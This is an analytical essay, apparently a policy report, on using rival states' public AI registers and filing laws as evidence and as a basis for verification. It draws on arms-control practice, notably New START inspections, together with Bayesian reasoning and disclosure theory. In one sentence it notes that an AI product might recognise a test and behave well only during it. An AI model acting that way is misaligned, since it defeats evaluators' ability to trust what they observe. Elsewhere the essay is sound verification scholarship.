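# Public records of state AI governance as a basis for verification between rival states

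## Registers, confidence-building measures and verification

Many governments now keep records of the artificial intelligence that companies and public bodies use in their territory, and publish part of them. Some of these records are lists of AI systems. Others are laws that require companies to report a system, or decrees that decide which office may approve it, restrict it or order it off the market. Officials write them to supervise firms and inform the public domestically. Foreign governments can also read what is published, so rival states might use it as evidence about each other, and perhaps as a basis for agreements that each side can check.

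A rival's regulator might publish a list of more than a thousand AI services, each with a name, a provider and a date, much as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does for generative AI. A foreign government could learn from this list that some authority has enough reach to make a thousand providers come forward. It could also look up the companies and, if the list grows every month, follow the pace. The list would not show what the providers had to prove, how many applied and failed, or whether the product on sale today matches the one the company described. It would also reveal almost nothing about the systems that a defence ministry will probably care about most, because they fall outside the list's purpose. These include the systems of the armed forces and the security services, and models that a laboratory runs only on its own premises.

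In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, as China's state news agency confirmed (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was also unclear at the time which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

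### Legibility at home and abroad

Legibility here means how well an outsider can tell from a state's records what the state governs, which office governs it and under which rules. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses it in a slightly different sense, for the way states make their own societies readable to their own officials. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an editorial note on his work, describes legibility as the ability to know what is really going on in a governed population or territory.

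In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes a road in Connecticut that joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher could confuse the road with the Durham Roads in several other nearby towns, so the state calls it Route 77. Land surveys, property registers, censuses and inherited surnames did the same job on a larger scale by letting officials who had never visited a place identify what was in it.

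A foreign analyst reading a rival's AI register is much like Scott's official, an outsider without local knowledge, but has far less power. The official could send an assessor or impose a fine, while the analyst must rely on whatever the other state chose to publish. Scott's warnings about official records therefore apply more strongly between states than within one.

Scott compares state records to abridged maps of a society, which "represented only that slice of it that interested the official observer". The scope of an AI register is similarly limited to what worries the domestic regulator, such as public chatbots or software that sorts job applicants. If the register does not cover military systems, their absence from it is not evidence of concealment or restraint.

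Scott also discusses outsiders' reliance on local guides. His example is the film *Witness*, in which a detective looks for a boy in an Amish community. The Amish have no telephones, so the directory is useless, and many families share a surname. The detective gets nowhere until the boy's mother helps him. An outsider who has to rely on such a "local tracker", with no independent source of information, can easily be manipulated. A government that knows a rival's AI policy only from the rival's own website is in the detective's position, except that its guide is also the party under investigation.

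Keeping records also changes the behavior being recorded. From the time of the Directory until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a good proxy for size that an assessor could count from the street. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. Companies would probably adjust their filings in a similar way once they learned which words attract scrutiny, and ministries would probably adjust their entries once they learned that foreign intelligence services read the register.

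A government also cannot disclose what it has never found out. Scott stresses how little pre-modern states knew about their subjects, and how the Florentine census of 1427 failed largely because Tuscans stalled. A modern regulator may likewise not know which models are running in its own country's data centres. A gap in a rival's record may reflect deceit, lack of interest or ignorance, and the published record alone does not show which.

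### Register, filing regime and authority structure

Separating three kinds of record is useful because a reader can learn different facts from each. Analysts often speak of "the Chinese registry" or "the EU rules" as if each were one thing.

A register is a list of AI systems or services that an authority keeps and at least partly publishes. It is useful for counting those systems or services and finding names. Its entries tend to be short, so an outsider can check little beyond whether the company and product exist.

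A filing regime is a legal duty to submit information about an AI system to an authority, which may then publish some of it. The text of the law is normally public, so a foreign reader can find out who must file which documents, when, and under what penalty. The regulator usually does not publish the documents themselves, so an outsider may know that every provider must submit a safety assessment without ever seeing one.

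An authority structure is the published allocation of powers to approve, restrict, stop or answer for AI systems. It matters most when something goes wrong and a foreign government needs to know who could switch a system off or whom to call. It also bears on promises about human control. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If either state published an order naming the officer who must give consent, its promise would be clearer, but the order would not show whether anyone consulted that officer before an operation. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the related point that published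 principles are unconvincing when a state's conduct clearly contradicts them.

The records are much more useful when read together. A register with a thousand entries might cover nearly every service in the country or only a tenth of them. Readers can judge which is more likely only from the filing law, which defines who should have filed. The authority structure shows who could have granted an exemption.

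Arms control has long involved asking states to declare both their facilities and their rules. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states exchange a set of lettered forms, which Puscas describes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Form A covers research centres and laboratories and Form G covers vaccine production facilities, so both work much like registers. States use Form E to report legislation, regulations and other measures.

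### From public information to verification

An agency that publishes a register does not promise foreign governments that the register is accurate. Any duty the agency has to keep it accurate is to domestic companies and citizens. If an entry is wrong, the agency can correct it without having broken a commitment to another state.

A declaration is a state's own statement to others about what it has or does. Suppose the foreign ministry sends the same thousand names to its counterpart, with a note saying that these are all the generative AI services it has approved for public use as of 1 January. The list and the evidence behind it are unchanged, but the state has now made a claim with a date and a scope, and the recipient can hold it to that claim later. Such a claim carries some weight even without a treaty. Puscas reports from discussions among arms-control specialists that voluntary commitments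 create an expectation of compliance, and that states have faced stern political reactions when they abruptly dropped long-standing practices such as nuclear self-reporting.

In a data exchange, the parties give each other declarations in an agreed format and at agreed times. Without an agreed format, their figures are rarely comparable, because one government may count models, another the applications built on top of them, and a third only the systems it considers dangerous. The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had this problem when they began exchanging information on cyber security without an agreed vocabulary. As Puscas describes, they undertook to send each other lists of their national terms with an explanation of each. An agreed timetable makes a missing declaration informative. If a declaration is due every January and none arrives, the other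 side knows that a deadline has been missed, whereas it can infer little from a website that nobody has updated for six months.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces uncertainty between rivals without limiting what they may have. Lonergan describes CBMs as voluntary and non-binding, meant to reduce opacity and help rivals communicate so that tension or an accident is less likely to escalate. The idea entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to notify each other of major military activities and to invite observers. Because the term describes a measure's purpose, CBMs do not fit neatly between data exchange and verification. A data exchange between rivals is normally a CBM, but so was the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which carried only messages.

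Some CBMs do impose limits. Puscas puts these "constraint" measures in a separate class and cites the OSCE's Vienna Document of 1999, which restricts how often states may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks within three years. Even this measure restricts only how armies use their tanks and does not limit how many they may own.

Verification means checking a state's declaration or promise against evidence that the state does not fully control. The evidence might come from an inspector's own instruments or from satellites and other remote sensors, which negotiators call national technical means. Inspectors work on the host's territory, often with its escorts, so their independence is a matter of degree, but the host must not be able to dictate their findings.

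CBMs and verification can overlap. The Stockholm Document of 1986 provided for verifiable CBMs, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections alongside annual exchanges of military information. In 2013 a group of governmental experts on outer space drew up test questions for any such measure, which Puscas reproduces. The questions cover who should carry out the measure, who will be able to confirm that it has been carried out, and what has to be demonstrated, when and how. States exchanging AI registers could establish from the start who carries out the measure, but they would still have to negotiate how it would be confirmed and by whom.

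That negotiation is harder for AI than it was for tanks. According to the CNAS paper, outsiders cannot readily inspect an autonomous system's programming, which is a major hurdle for arms control, but they can watch how the system behaves. This helps somewhat with a chatbot on the open market, since a foreign official can open an account and try it, but not with a model that never leaves a laboratory, where outsiders cannot observe its behaviour.

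A state's need for verification depends on how it plans to use the information. If it only wants to avoid misunderstanding, a somewhat unreliable declaration may still be better than none, provided that no state relaxes its precautions because of it. By contrast, the CNAS paper describes how a country that cut its investment in military AI because it believed its adversaries were following a code of conduct would be exposed if they cheated.

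### Correctness and completeness

Anyone who checks a declaration has to ask whether its contents are true (correctness) and whether it includes everything it should (completeness). People often confuse these two questions, but they should be kept separate.

Suppose a restaurant owner gives a health inspector a list of the kitchen's six refrigerators and their temperatures. The inspector can check that the list is correct in ten minutes by opening each refrigerator and reading a thermometer. The list can't show whether it is complete, because every entry would still be true if the owner had left out a seventh refrigerator that was too warm. To discover the omission, the inspector has to look in the cellar or notice that the kitchen takes delivery of more meat than six refrigerators can hold.

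If an owner of seven refrigerators lists six and leaves out the seventh on purpose, the list is a curated disclosure, meaning a record whose entries may be true but were selected to serve the discloser. Checking that the listed refrigerators are cold, however many are checked, cannot expose the omission or show that the list is complete. A single unlisted refrigerator would prove it incomplete, but finding one requires evidence from outside the list.

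Nuclear inspection involves the same distinction. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. The agency therefore has to establish both that no one has diverted declared material and that the state has no undeclared material or activities. States have occasionally disputed its authority to check for undeclared material and activities, though law and practice have supported that authority since the early 1990s.

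Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over readers of AI registers because a treaty defines what a state must declare, and fissile material is a physical substance with known properties. No treaty defines the full set of AI systems that a state ought to declare, so an outsider can judge a register's completeness only against the filing law behind it. The state that keeps the register also wrote that law, including its exemptions. A register could therefore be correct in every entry and complete under that law, yet omit every system that a rival has reason to fear.

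## How much a rival's disclosure should change a judgement

An analyst who opens a rival's AI register should first write down the exact claim the record is supposed to support. For example, an entry might give a chatbot's name, its provider and the date the regulator accepted the filing. A government might cite that entry to show that the chatbot exists, that the regulator applied its safety rules, that some office could order the service off the market, or that the state is keeping a promise not to deploy a more dangerous kind of system.

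The analyst then asks how likely the same entry would be if the claim were false. A regulator has little reason to invent a chatbot that anyone can look up, so the entry is good evidence that the product exists. It is much weaker evidence about the safety rules, because a regulator that reads every safety assessment and one that approves them without reading them would publish the same name and date. On the power to stop a service, the entry adds little to the published law, and an analyst would learn more from seeing a service disappear after the office ordered it off the market. The entry gives almost no support to the promise, because a state that broke it would not list the forbidden system.

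### A worked example

An analyst can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much a disclosure should change a judgement. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that the regulator tested a chatbot before approving it. Suppose also that the register would carry an entry with probability 0.9 if the regulator had tested the chatbot and 0.8 if it had not. Among 100 tested and 100 untested chatbots, 90 of the tested ones and 80 of the untested ones would have entries. An entry therefore belongs to a tested chatbot in 90 cases out of 170, so finding one raises the analyst's probability only from 0.5 to 0.53.

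Now suppose that a foreign inspector checks the regulator's claim to have tested a chatbot, and that the chatbot passes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Out of 100 tested and 100 untested chatbots, 90 tested and 30 untested ones would pass, so a pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if it appears | Probability of the claim if it does not |
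|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Passed inspection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The entry and the inspection are equally likely when the claim is true and differ only in how likely they are when it is false. Analysts most easily forget to estimate this second figure, which is a matter of judgement and will usually be a range. If the analyst thinks an untested chatbot would get an entry with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the updated probability that the claim is true lies between 0.60 and 0.50, so the entry is weak evidence across the whole range.

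A long register may provide little more evidence than a short one. Ten entries of this kind would raise the analyst's confidence in a general claim about the regulator's diligence from 0.5 to about 0.76 if they were independent evidence, but one office publishes all ten under one policy. If that office approves files without reading them, all ten entries will look fine, and the tenth will add almost no evidence to the first.

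An inspection can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification, as nuclear inspectors do, into checking declared AI uses and ruling out undeclared ones. A state that wants to avoid detection will cheat in whichever way is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 70 per cent of lies about declared data centres but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres. A cheating state would then hide a data centre and pass the inspection with probability 0.8. A clean inspection would therefore be no stronger evidence that the state keeps a limit everywhere than the register entry was.

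### Cheap talk and costly signals

A false claim often produces the same record as a true one because the record takes so little to produce. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Cheap talk can still be useful where both sides want the same outcome. For instance, if a military AI system fails near a border, both governments may want the other to know that it was an accident. Cheap talk works badly when the sender would gain from being believed whether or not the message is true, as when a state says it is holding back.

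*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment in front of a domestic audience that will punish them if they break it.

AI registers fit neither description well. Running one takes staff and computers, but the expense is small for a large state and no greater for a dishonest government than for an honest one. A burden distinguishes the two only if it is heavier for the dishonest government. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, similarly finds that costly signals can reassure mistrustful states if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for Kydd's model in laboratory experiments.

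Tying hands is a little more promising. A government that publishes an order naming the official who must approve a deployment gives its critics a rule to hold it to. How much this constrains the government depends on whether critics can find out about a breach and complain about it in public, so the same order is probably a stronger commitment in a country with independent courts and newspapers than in one without them.

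A state could also offer to let its rival choose twenty register entries a year and read the complete files behind them. These checks would expose a government that had invented its safety assessments. A government with genuine files would have less to fear from making the offer, but it might still decline to do so because the files could contain other information it has good reason to protect.

### What silence shows

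Economists have argued that silence can be as informative as speech. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each derived this result in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it simply. Suppose five governments have tested 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the AI services they approved, and each can prove its figure. If none of them publishes, a reader will assume the average, 50 per cent, for each of them, so the government at 90 gains by publishing. The average of the other four is 40, so the government at 70 publishes too, which lowers the average again. This continues until only the government at 10 per cent has no reason to publish, and readers can infer its figure from its silence.

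The argument holds only if governments can withhold a figure but cannot fake one, and readers know that each government has a figure to publish.

How easily a state can check a rival's statement depends on the claim. A foreign official can confirm that a chatbot is on sale, but usually cannot confirm that a regulator read its safety assessment. Testing the product is of limited help because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider might recognise the test and behave well during it, and a product's behaviour does not settle how the company trained it. If governments can publish false figures without much risk, one whose true figure is 10 per cent will publish 90, and neither its statement nor anyone else's silence will carry much information.

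An analyst also rarely knows what a rival's regulator has found. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that a state is keeping a limit, and assumes that a compliant state always publishes proof when it has any. If the analyst is certain that a compliant state would have proof, silence reduces the probability of compliance to zero. If a compliant state would have proof 60 per cent of the time, silence reduces it to 0.29, and if 20 per cent of the time, to 0.44. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a similar general result: the more evidence a receiver expects the sender to hold, the more sceptically the receiver treats whatever the sender discloses.

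The filing law also helps an analyst interpret silence. If it makes every provider submit a test report, the regulator should have the reports, so failing to produce one when asked is more suspicious than silence about something that no law requires anyone to record. Withholding one company's report reveals nothing about that company if the regulator never publishes any company's test reports. But if the regulator published them every month for two years and then stopped, the analyst needs to explain the change.

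CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that a discloser who is unsure what the audience wants to hear may be safest staying silent. A government that publishes AI records has several audiences at once. Evidence of strict controls might reassure a rival, or it might lead the rival to think that the state's laboratories have fallen behind and that this is a good time to press ahead. A government that cannot tell which reading will prevail may therefore stay silent even if it has nothing discreditable to hide.

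Readers may also fail to suspect that a rival has withheld unfavourable information when they should. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A sensible buyer would ask which charts the salesman didn't bring. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable, and that many recipients were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Foreign ministries get very little such feedback, since years may pass before they learn what a rival left out, if they ever do.

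### Access that also helps an attacker

Another assumption of the disclosure argument is that disclosing has no downside for the discloser. For states, this is often the least realistic assumption. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the access a state needs to catch its rival cheating may also reveal what it would need to know to attack or outbuild that rival. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

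In their model one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The watched state will keep an arms-control deal only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished, λ is the chance a secret programme succeeds within one period, and k is what the programme costs. On the left, S is the value the deal creates for the two sides together. The other state can offer S as a reward for compliance and withdraw it if it discovers cheating. It discovers cheating either when the weapons appear, with probability λ, or when the monitor detects the programme before it succeeds, with probability τ(1 − λ). The factor δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ, and if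 τ is too low the deal fails.

A higher detection probability, τ, usually requires more access, and that access may improve the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and the host state, foreseeing this, refuses to allow that much access. So there is a minimum τ that the monitor needs and a maximum that the host can safely allow. If the monitor needs at least 0.6 and the host can safely allow 0.7, a deal is possible. If the host can safely allow only 0.4, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that without the maximum, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

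They use the trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals to grant access as a sign that he was hiding weapons activity.

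Their mistake fits the arithmetic above. Suppose, again for illustration, that a guilty Iraq would refuse access with probability 0.9. An analyst who thinks an innocent Iraq would refuse with probability 0.1 will raise the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.90 after a refusal. If an innocent Iraq would actually refuse with probability 0.8, because it feared assassination, the same refusal should raise the probability of guilt only to 0.53.

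Some states refuse inspection to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to protect it. Coe and Vaynman note that capital ships were easier to limit between the wars because spies could see them under construction, so no state had to let inspectors in.

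How much an analyst can infer from a refusal to allow inspection depends on what else is kept at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worse for closed states, and for sites run by the armed forces or security services, because inspectors there would come across more unrelated secrets. An analyst should therefore draw a weaker conclusion when a secretive government declines to open an AI laboratory than when an open one declines to open a similar laboratory owned by a private firm. But other sources also reveal less about the secretive government, so the analyst has less evidence to make up for the weaker conclusion.

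Baker and colleagues observe that a verification regime could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption is fair only if an innocent party could cooperate without revealing much beyond its compliance. An AI laboratory would be giving away model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), training methods and users' data. Baker and colleagues therefore emphasise ways of checking that keep such material confidential. Negotiators found a similar compromise in the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor to detect missiles of the banned type without revealing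 the technical details of the others.

AI may be a harder case than missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rated 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely each is used across the armed forces and the economy. Widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons, fall into a "dead zone" where arms-control agreements almost never emerged. Large AI models appear to belong there too. The same model can draft advertisements or help plan a military operation, and an inspector who examined the computers it runs on might learn about many other activities. CNAS adds that rivals may find it harder to judge each other's strength as military capability moves into software, though it says AI tools for intelligence analysis could make this easier.

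Public registers largely avoid the trade-off because they contain little that an attacker could use, but this also limits their value as evidence. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that strengthens its position, with or without an agreement. If so, what a rival publishes unprompted is mainly what it is comfortable with others knowing.

### Records written for domestic use

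One might object that a regulator keeps its register to control companies at home, not to impress foreign governments. If it recorded invented approvals, it would lose track of its own market, and the firms, customers and courts that use the register would run into the errors. On this argument, an entry in a working administrative record is less likely to be false than a declaration drafted by a foreign ministry, so it should count for more.

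Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' choices at home can shape their reputation abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. When Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and loosened the limits on Jewish emigration, American officials began to trust him more. A domestic reform can be more credible than a diplomatic gesture, because what a leader gains or loses from it depends mostly on conditions at home and less on how a rival responds.

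However, Western governments could see for themselves that Sakharov was back in Moscow, whereas a register entry only reports an official act. The regulator also chooses which part of the report to publish, as the CAC does with the documents that Chinese providers file. Officials need the complete file for their work, so the domestic argument gives good grounds for trusting that file, but weaker grounds for trusting the published extract.

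The choice of which extract to publish can greatly reduce what a foreign reader learns, as a last set of illustrative figures shows. Suppose that a provider's confidential file shows a pass with probability 0.9 if the regulator applied its rules properly and 0.2 if it did not. A reader who saw a pass in the file would raise the probability that the rules were properly applied from 0.5 to 0.82. Now suppose that the regulator publishes an entry for every pass and also for half of the failures, perhaps because those companies are well connected. An entry then appears with probability 0.95 if the rules were properly applied and 0.6 if they were not. A foreign reader who sees only the entry can move from 0.5 only to 0.61, even though the confidential files are as informative as before.

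The regulator can also leave entries out of the public list without harming its own work, because it still has the full list. A list's domestic use is therefore better evidence that the published entries are correct than that the list is complete. The evidence for correctness also depends on whether anyone in the country relies on the published list. If app stores refuse to carry a service that is missing from it, or customers look up a supplier there before signing a contract, a false or missing entry will hurt someone who has a reason to complain. If the people who need the information use the confidential file instead, the public list could be wrong for years without causing the regulator any trouble.

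The argument also weakens once foreign governments act on the register. If one offered to relax an export control in return for a longer list of approved systems, the officials who maintain the list would have a reason to write it for a foreign audience.

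## How arms-control data exchanges are built and checked

States write arms-control declarations for a foreign audience, and each side assumes that the other may have a reason to lie, so negotiators have had to work out how the recipient could catch a false entry. Since the 1980s, treaties between Washington and Moscow have required the two sides to exchange data and notifications and to confirm them through on-site inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

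The most recent of these treaties was New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It covered long-range nuclear forces: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. Both countries had until February 2018 to reach its limits, and the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported the totals they announced that month.

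| What the treaty counted | Limit | United States, February 2018 | Russia, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 652 | 527 |
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 779 |

### One missile through the system

Some Russian ICBMs travel in a launch canister, a closed tube around the missile. When a factory finished such a missile, the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required Russia to mark its first stage with a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, and repeat it on the canister. Once the missile was in service, the number also had to appear on or near its launcher. Russia chose the technique and size of the mark, but it could never change the number and had to give it to the United States.

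With these numbers, American analysts had a list of individual missiles instead of just a total. If an inspector had found a single missile whose number wasn't on the list, that would have proved the list incomplete. But Russia could in principle have put the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would have noticed only if they found the copy at a site where the database did not place that missile.

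Every six months each government sent the other updated data on its forces as of 1 March or 1 September. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), an update gave the total number of warheads counted towards the limit, the totals on land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. For instance, the new ICBM might have been one of 27 at a base whose missiles carried 60 warheads in total.

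If the missile later moved from the base to a storage depot, Russia had to report its new location and status, and its warheads no longer counted toward the deployed total. The two governments sent such notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. They had exchanged more than 14,700 by early 2018, an average of nearly six a day.

Each side could also use the notifications to check an update against the one before. If the base had 27 missiles on 1 March, and Russia reported during the summer that three had left and one had arrived, the September update had to show 25. A government that wanted to hide a missile would have had to keep false records consistent for years, while the other side compared them with satellite pictures and inspectors' reports.

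Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Up to ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The rest were "Type Two" inspections, which covered items such as stored or eliminated missiles. Both countries each used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2018 they had conducted 252 between them, the maximum for seven years.

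The inspecting team flew to an agreed airport and had up to four hours after landing to name the site it wanted to see, which left the host little time to rearrange anything. At a missile base, the host first declared how many reentry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, sat on each deployed missile. The treaty counted each reentry vehicle as one warhead. The inspectors chose one missile only after this declaration, then read its identifier and counted its reentry vehicles.

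Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which one they would pick. Suppose Russia had understated the warheads on one missile in ten at every base. Each inspection would then have had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a false figure, and ten inspections in a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If Russia had understated only one missile in fifty, the chance over the year would have been 18 per cent. The State Department argued that the risk of detection could deter Russia from making false declarations. On these figures, that risk would have been a much stronger deterrent to large-scale cheating than to adding a few extra warheads.

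The rules also protected the host. Inspectors could bring tape measures, flashlights, seals and neutron detectors, but the host could impound any item it thought could be used for something unrelated to the inspection. If a question arose about an object or a building, the inspectors and their escorts agreed on the angle of a photograph, and an escort took it with the host's camera. The inspectors checked that the print was sharp, and both sides signed it. These procedures addressed the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The drawback was that inspectors relied on the host's equipment for part of their evidence.

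Suppose the inspectors counted four reentry vehicles on a missile that Russia had declared with three. If the two sides could not explain the difference on the spot, their governments could take it to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of American and Russian officials that had to meet at least twice a year. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that some disagreements were inevitable, however hard negotiators tried to put every detail into the text. The commission settled matters by agreement, so it could not impose an answer on either government.

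One of Russia's main complaints was about what belonged in the count. In February 2018 its foreign ministry publicly objected to how the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52H bombers. The American total of launchers and bombers was exactly 800, so counting even one converted launcher would have put it over the limit. Some of the conversions were reversible. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for conversion work on submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, although reopening them would probably take months or years.

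### What satellites added

Eighteen visits a year could cover only a small part of either country's forces. For the rest, each side relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites. These sensors can count missile silos and track submarine construction, but they cannot easily count the reentry vehicles under a missile's nose. The State Department therefore valued the data, notifications and inspections for information that American sensors could not supply alone.

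The sensors in turn covered places that inspectors did not visit. Inspectors went to declared or formerly declared facilities, so they were unlikely to find a missile hidden in an unlisted warehouse, but a satellite might photograph the missile on its way there. The declared data made such a photograph more useful, because an analyst who saw a launcher could check whether the other side had reported one at that place.

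A state could defeat this kind of monitoring by jamming or blinding the other side's satellites. Each party therefore promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The promise also gave each government some confidence that the other was not attacking the systems that warn of a nuclear strike. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that, with the treaty gone, analysts who see interference with an early-warning satellite might suspect that an attack has begun.

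New START also provided for exchanges of telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. The two governments had to agree each year, in the commission, on how many launches the exchanges would cover. When the commission stopped meeting, they could no longer agree on a number, and the exchanges lapsed.

### Why the declarations were checkable

Missiles suit this kind of accounting because they are large and expensive, and each country had only hundreds in service, so officials could give each one a number and track it for years. (The owner of an AI model can copy it in minutes, and the copy has no serial number of its own.) Warheads are smaller and easier to move, so the treaty counted only those on deployed missiles, not those in reserve.

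The two sides also had to agree on what to count. The first START treaty, which New START replaced, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, a count of launchers then gave the maximum number of warheads but not necessarily the actual number. New START counted the reentry vehicles on each missile, which was more accurate but required inspectors to examine missiles in person.

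The negotiators kept a simpler rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, far more than the number it had to declare for them. An honest American declaration therefore left out most of these weapons. This did not mislead the Russian government, since both governments had agreed to the rule, but a reader who took the declared total as the size of the arsenal would have badly underestimated it.

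Inspectors needed rules even for measuring a missile's length, because two honest teams could otherwise have measured the same missile differently and accused each other of cheating. For a missile in a canister, they measured the canister from end to end and ignored anything that stuck out. They took each measurement at least twice, averaged the results, and accepted a figure within three per cent of the declared one.

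The treaty also required each government to hand over scale diagrams of its facilities, showing coordinates, the boundaries of each inspection site and the structures meant for the weapons. A government could enlarge a site by sending a notification and a new diagram. To exclude a building that had not been demolished, it needed the other side's agreement in the commission, including agreement on an inspection of the part it wanted to exclude. This prevented a government from hiding a building simply by redrawing the boundary. The diagrams left some gaps. For example, where a facility had several separate sites, inspectors had no right to examine a vehicle travelling between them until it arrived.

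These rules defined a complete list, but only within the treaty's scope. A complete list could still omit every tactical nuclear weapon, the shorter-range kind meant for use on or near a battlefield, and every warhead in storage. American officials came to see the omission of tactical weapons as a serious fault. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Stored warheads matter because missiles can hold more warheads than they normally carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both filled all the available space. The two rivals had at least negotiated the treaty's scope, whereas a state that keeps an AI register usually decides alone what it covers.

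### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document applies a looser version of this method to conventional forces in Europe and beyond. Under the current version, from 2011, OSCE members exchange information about their forces every year and notify each other of larger exercises. Foreign officers may observe some of those exercises. They may also make evaluation visits to units and compare what they find with each unit's entry in the annual exchange.

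The Vienna Document 2011 covers equipment such as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft, but not warships. States also use it to share information about military budgets, doctrines and research. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) says these exchanges are meant to let a state show that it has no aggressive plans and to help other states notice when its behaviour does not fit what it has told them.

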